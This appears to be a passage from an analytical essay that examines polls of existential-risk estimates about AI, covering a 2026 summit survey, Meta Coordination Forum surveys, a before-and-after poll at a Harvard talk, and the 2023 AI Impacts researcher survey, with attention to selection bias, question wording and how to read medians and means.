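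The second problem is probably the smaller one. The organisers did not say how many respondents kept their answers private. If 30 did, and all of them answered below 14%, the median of all 89 answers would be the fifteenth-lowest published answer, or about 14%. If all 30 answered above 50%, the median would rise to about 50%. These are extreme cases, and a handful of private answers would barely change the median.

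The choice of whom to invite caused more argument. A critic in the comments wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for the views common in effective altruism and at two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that people with these views do perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, recommended memos by some of the best-known members of the same circle, polled the attendees, and then presented the results as the opinion of "leaders and key thinkers". Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then ranked first in the poll.

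One of the organisers, who posts as OllieRodriguez, accepted that the summit selects for such views and confirmed that some people had answered after reading the memos and the agenda. OllieRodriguez thought it likely that many others had answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, but they soon started ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones received fewer votes than others. OllieRodriguez had also heard disagreements about resources before the survey, and these were part of the reason for running it, so many attendees must already have had opinions on the subject.

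If the form recorded submission times, the organisers could partly settle this by comparing answers from before and after the memos went online. A difference would not prove that the memos changed anyone's mind, because early respondents may differ from late ones in other ways. But if people who answered before the memos went online were just as keen on work against human takeover, the critic's explanation would look much weaker.

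The complaint about memos applies mainly to the resource questions. The risk estimate depends more on who was invited, and the direction of that bias is unclear. Another commenter listed five groups outside the circle that the critic had described, including Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, and MIRI, whose staff had given by far the highest estimates in Bensinger's 2021 poll. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation.

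Taken literally, the critic's 30% implies that the mean for the whole field could depend heavily on the other 70%. If those people had a mean estimate of 10%, the mean for the whole field would be about 17% (0.3 × 34.1 + 0.7 × 10). If they were as pessimistic as some of MIRI's staff and had a mean estimate of 60%, it would be about 52%. Both the 10% and the 60% are invented. A summit with a wider range of guests would probably have produced a wider spread of answers, but not necessarily a lower median.

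People who think the risk is very small were missing, since the lowest published answer was 5%. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had put the chance of extinction at 1%. The summit question covered more outcomes, but that alone is unlikely to explain why none of the 59 people answered 1% or 2%. Another commenter suggested that the guest list also favoured people who expect advanced AI soon, because those who think it is far away have less reason to work on its dangers. Many people who worry about the present harms of AI call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

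The phrase "leaders and key thinkers" may also be inaccurate, because an event that mixes newcomers with established figures is a poor sample of leaders. Labenz and Thomson (2023), in *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, describe how guests were chosen for an earlier summit with about 160 places. A committee of eight advisers picked some of them, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. Labenz and Thomson write that the summit was not an attempt to gather the people doing the most valuable work. The organisers may have chosen guests differently in 2026.

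### Other meetings

A search found no similar polls at the summit's other editions or at the Cambridge conferences on catastrophic risk. Leaders of the effective altruism movement have answered questionnaires at their own meetings, but the published summaries mostly cover money, staff and strategy and give no probability of extinction.

These questionnaires still show how results can change with the guest list and the answer options. At the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run the movement's organisations, respondents thought on average that 47% of the movement's resources should go towards reducing existential risk from AI. A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* gave an average of 26.8% for AI safety. The 2024 respondents divided the resources among a longer list of causes, which tends to lower each share, so the drop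 does not necessarily mean that leaders had lost interest in AI. The organisers had also chosen the 25 respondents in 2024 with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions.

Agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas also fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale. The question was the same in both years, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. But Rethink Priorities warns that it may reflect a change in who was invited rather than in anyone's opinion.

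The 2023 forum's organisers also sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, of whom 19 replied. Justen, Base and Li, who ran it, tell readers to treat the results as the views of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism know well. (Base is OllieRodriguez's former surname.) That description would also suit the results of the summit survey.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

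The summit dispute did not settle how much a poll's result depends on what people have just heard or read. A survey the following month measured this directly, though with a very different audience. On 11 March 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky about superintelligent AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions.

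Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the audience's opinions at the start and end of the event. Of about 180 people, 129 filled in the first form and 113 the second, and the organisers could match both forms for 89 people. The participants were members of the public, not researchers on the subject. About half worked outside academia, 15% were retired, and only eight were university academic staff.

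The main question was about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. They chose one of seven bands, and the organisers used each band's midpoint for their calculations. The median rose from the 40–60% band (midpoint 50%) to the 60–80% band (midpoint 70%).

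The 20-point rise in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. The bands in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so the median jumped that far when a few people moved up a band. The mean is the better guide to the size of the change here, and it rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times.

The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. If each had been equally likely to go either way, at least 29 would have moved up only about once in 17,000 such events. How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

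| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The 89th person had heard nothing about it before.)

The summit's guests were much more like the last two groups than the first. If the Harvard pattern holds for them, reading a few memos would have moved their risk estimates only slightly. But the evidence about the experts is thin, because the fall comes from two people. A residential meeting of colleagues could also have a stronger effect than an hour in a lecture hall.

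Most of the Oxford respondents in 2008 were probably closer to the Harvard newcomers. The Harvard result makes it more plausible that Yudkowsky's lecture raised their estimate of the risk from AI, if they heard it before answering, but it can't show by how much. A 12-point rise from near 50% can't be applied to people whose median was 5%, and the Harvard form had a single band for all answers below 5%.

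Because the same people answered both times, differences between early and late respondents can't explain the change, as they could at the summit. Outside news is also an unlikely cause, since the two forms were little more than an hour apart. It is harder to tell why people changed their answers. Some were presumably convinced by an argument that was new to them. Others may have felt that the speaker wanted a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this possibility but think the anonymous form reduced the pressure. People may also have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would have made the change smaller.

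The matching may have removed some sceptics. Forty people filled in only the first form, and those who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave early or ignore the second one. The only speaker had co-written both the book and the study. A speaker who thought the danger exaggerated might have lowered the same audience's estimates. The organisers did not follow people up later, so it is not known how long the higher estimates lasted.

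The change in estimates also doesn't show whether people became more accurate. Participants whose estimates rose also tended to report more confidence, which Kestin and Soares interpreted as a sign that the participants had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker with a weak argument could also leave an audience more worried and more confident.

Before the talk, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, but the event's title probably explains much of the difference, by attracting people who were already worried. The discussion raised agreement by only three points, to 96%. Agreement could hardly have risen much further, but the share who agreed strongly rose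 from 73% to 85%.

### AI researchers away from an event

The Harvard question came from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Respondents received different versions of the question. The 1,321 who received the version closest to the Harvard one gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
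|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | As for the AI researchers, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience after the talk, 2026 | As before the talk | 60–80% | 56.9% |

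Before the talk, the Harvard audience's mean was about 34 points above the researchers', a gap over five times the rise during the event. Some of that gap must come from the assumption about companies, the answer bands and more than two years of progress in AI. The bands could matter a good deal, because the middle option was 40–60%, described on the form as roughly a coin flip. Still, the comparison suggests that who chose to attend affected the result more than anything they heard there.

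The summit's median was five times the researchers', but its mean was only about twice theirs. Evidently a sizeable minority of the researchers also gave high probabilities, and the two groups differ most in how many people gave low ones. The wording of the questions also contributed to the gap. The researchers were asked to count disempowerment only if it was as permanent and severe as extinction, whereas the summit question counted any permanent disempowerment. The summit question also covered all hazards, though it had a deadline and the researchers' question did not.

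The 15% response rate could have introduced a different kind of selection bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organisers tried to limit this by paying respondents and describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure.

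People who refused to take part are harder to account for. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them take the viewpoint of people who expect disaster, and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question behind the 5% doesn't require that assumption.

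A rough calculation suggests that refusals of this kind would not have changed the median much. AI Impacts mention a very small informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents seemed to have stayed away because of their opinions. That would be about 1,700 people. If they would all have written zero, and the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, the median for all 20,000 would be the 45th percentile of the published answers, which was still 5%. The mean would fall from 16.2% to about 15%. The main weakness of this calculation is that nobody can check the assumption about the other non-respondents.

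Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully. This objection is harder to answer, since the organisers did not ask respondents to support their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. She does not regard the numbers as reliable forecasts, but thinks they disprove the claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

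The tournament's organisers had found that the public's estimates fell sharply when people answered in the form "1 in X", so some researchers who wrote 5% might have meant something far smaller. Grace finds this unlikely, because a person who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest.

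The researchers' answers are ambiguous in the same way as the summit's. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share was low, since several respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. Newspapers nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.
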